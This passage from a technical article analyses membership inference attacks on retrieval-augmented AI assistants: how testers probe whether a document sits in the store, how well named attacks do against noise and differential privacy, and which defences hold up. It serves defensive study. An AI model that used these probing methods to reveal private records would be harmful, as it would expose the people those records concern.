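P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*)

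and the same holds with the two stores swapped. (Many systems also allow a tiny extra probability, δ.) A smaller ε, often called the privacy budget, means stronger protection.

If *A* is the set of answers that a test counts as positive, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR. The likelihood ratio Λ also cannot exceed e^ε, however the tester chooses and scores the questions. The next table follows from the definition, with δ = 0 and ε covering all the tester's queries together.

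| Total ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 0.9999 |

Differential privacy strongly limits membership tests at an ε of 1 but gives almost no guarantee at an ε of 5 or 10, although a real test may still perform far below the theoretical limit.

*ScoreShield* (2026) describes two ways to provide the guarantee. In the first, the model reads each retrieved document separately, and a private mechanism combines the resulting probabilities for each token so that no single document can determine the token. In the second, the operator replaces the whole store once with a private synthetic version, which users can then query without limit.

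Privacy budgets are hard to compare. Zhang (2026) warns in *From One Query to Many* that a budget certified for one response does not limit a stream of queries, and that the same ε can mean different things depending on what it protects. By simple addition, 30 questions at ε = 0.1 each can use a total of 3. If the guarantee covers one chunk and the velartine report fills 40 chunks, the report's limit may be 40 times as large.

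*Private-RAG* (2025) addresses repeated queries with a privacy filter, which tracks cumulative privacy loss and stops before it exceeds the budget. *ScoreShield* cites a system that keeps a separate filter for each document and answers about 100 queries under a total ε of 10. Documents that many people ask about would use up their budgets first and no longer contribute to answers.

### What the noise costs and which signals it hides

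The private system that Choi and colleagues tested lost most of its accuracy at a total ε of 2. With five retrieved documents, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 73.0% to 25.5% on TriviaQA and from 27.2% to 3.0% on Natural Questions. The comparison doesn't include a run without retrieval, so it doesn't show whether users would have been better off without a document store.

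*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compares a private voting system with ordinary retrieval and with the model alone, in an experiment on Enron emails with GPT-2. The model alone had a perplexity of 3.31 (lower is better), and ordinary retrieval improved this to 2.87. The private voting system scored 42.17 at an ε of 1 and 4.22 at an ε of 5, both worse than using no documents. It beat the model alone only at ε values of 10 and 20, where the privacy guarantee is nearly meaningless. At an ε of 20 it still leaked only two items, compared with 13 for ordinary retrieval, but this measures copying, not membership.

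*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to use the privacy budget more carefully. It observes that a few keywords are enough to answer most questions, so its system privately selects the keywords that occur most often in draft answers and gives the model only those. This should work when several documents agree. A keyword such as "coffee" would probably not be selected if it came from a single report.

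The next table gives the average accuracy of three tests on Choi and colleagues' private system. Under differential privacy, the Interrogation Attack used 20 questions instead of 30, so that the privacy budget could be divided among them.

| Test | No defence | Total ε = 2 | Total ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| MBA | 87% | 51% | 52% |
| Interrogation Attack | 84% | 67% | 75% |

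S²MIA and MBA did no better than guessing at an ε of 2, or even at an ε of 100, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise evidently spoiled the answers that these tests score. On SCIDOCS, adding Mirabel at an ε of 2 lowered the Interrogation Attack's accuracy from 79% to 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. Noise in the output reduced the five-question Interrogation Attack's AUC to 0.52. It reduced the other attacks' AUCs far less and did not reduce DCMI's. In one of their examples, the answer to a yes/no question was "according", which the test could not score. They suggest that noise is less likely to change DCMI's yes or no answer because its question is more direct.

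The paper describes this noise as having an ε of 0.1, but the results are inconsistent with that guarantee. DCMI uses two queries, so its total ε would be 0.2 and its AUC could not exceed about 0.55, yet it averaged 0.89. The experiment therefore shows how one kind of noise affects each test, but not how differential privacy at an ε of 0.1 would affect them.

### A correct answer is also evidence

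Nguyen and colleagues argue that membership inference exploits the way RAG is designed to work, so a developer could not patch it like a bug. Answers are supposed to depend on the retrieved documents, so they contain traces of them.

Differential privacy quantifies the conflict. If a system without the velartine report would guess the number of patients correctly 2% of the time, a system with the report and an ε of 1 can be right at most 5.4% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 3.8 for that one question. A system with a low ε can still answer questions that many documents help to answer, such as how long migraine trials usually last, but it can't reliably look up a fact that only one document contains, and such lookups are often why a hospital wants the assistant.

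Access control avoids the conflict for some users. If the system searches only documents that the person asking may read, an unauthorised tester gets the same answers as if the report were not in the store, while an authorised clinician can still use it. The system has to filter the documents before ranking them, because a forbidden report could otherwise push another document out of the top few and change the answer. It also must not reply that the user lacks permission to see the report, since that confirms the report exists.

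Bodea and colleagues found that researchers have paid much less attention to protecting RAG datasets from unauthorised insiders than to preventing leaks to end users. They gave no proposed defence against membership inference a maturity score above 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Users may be allowed to use a document without being allowed to know that it is there. For example, a researcher might be allowed to ask a store of patient records which treatments work best, but not to learn whether a neighbour's record is among them. Differential privacy suits this task better, because the useful answer comes from many records.

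Query limits mainly slow down large searches. Screening thousands of documents would be impractical under a cap of 100 questions a day, but several tests need five questions or fewer per document, and a limit that low would make an assistant useless. Nguyen and colleagues suggest watching for sessions that repeatedly retrieve the same document, then asking for stronger authentication, giving vaguer answers or temporarily refusing to answer. They do not consider this a complete solution. A clinician reading up on one trial would also trigger these measures, and a refusal that depends on retrieving a particular document can reveal that the document is in the collection.

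Secrecy also hinders people with a legitimate reason to test. A publisher checking whether a commercial assistant uses its articles would get the same uninformative answers as an intruder, and would have even less reason to trust a negative result.

A public assistant is open to everyone, so it cannot restrict a document to authorised users. If it must answer precisely from a document, anyone who already has that document can gather evidence that the assistant has it too. An operator who needs to keep the document's presence secret would have to keep it out of that assistant's store.
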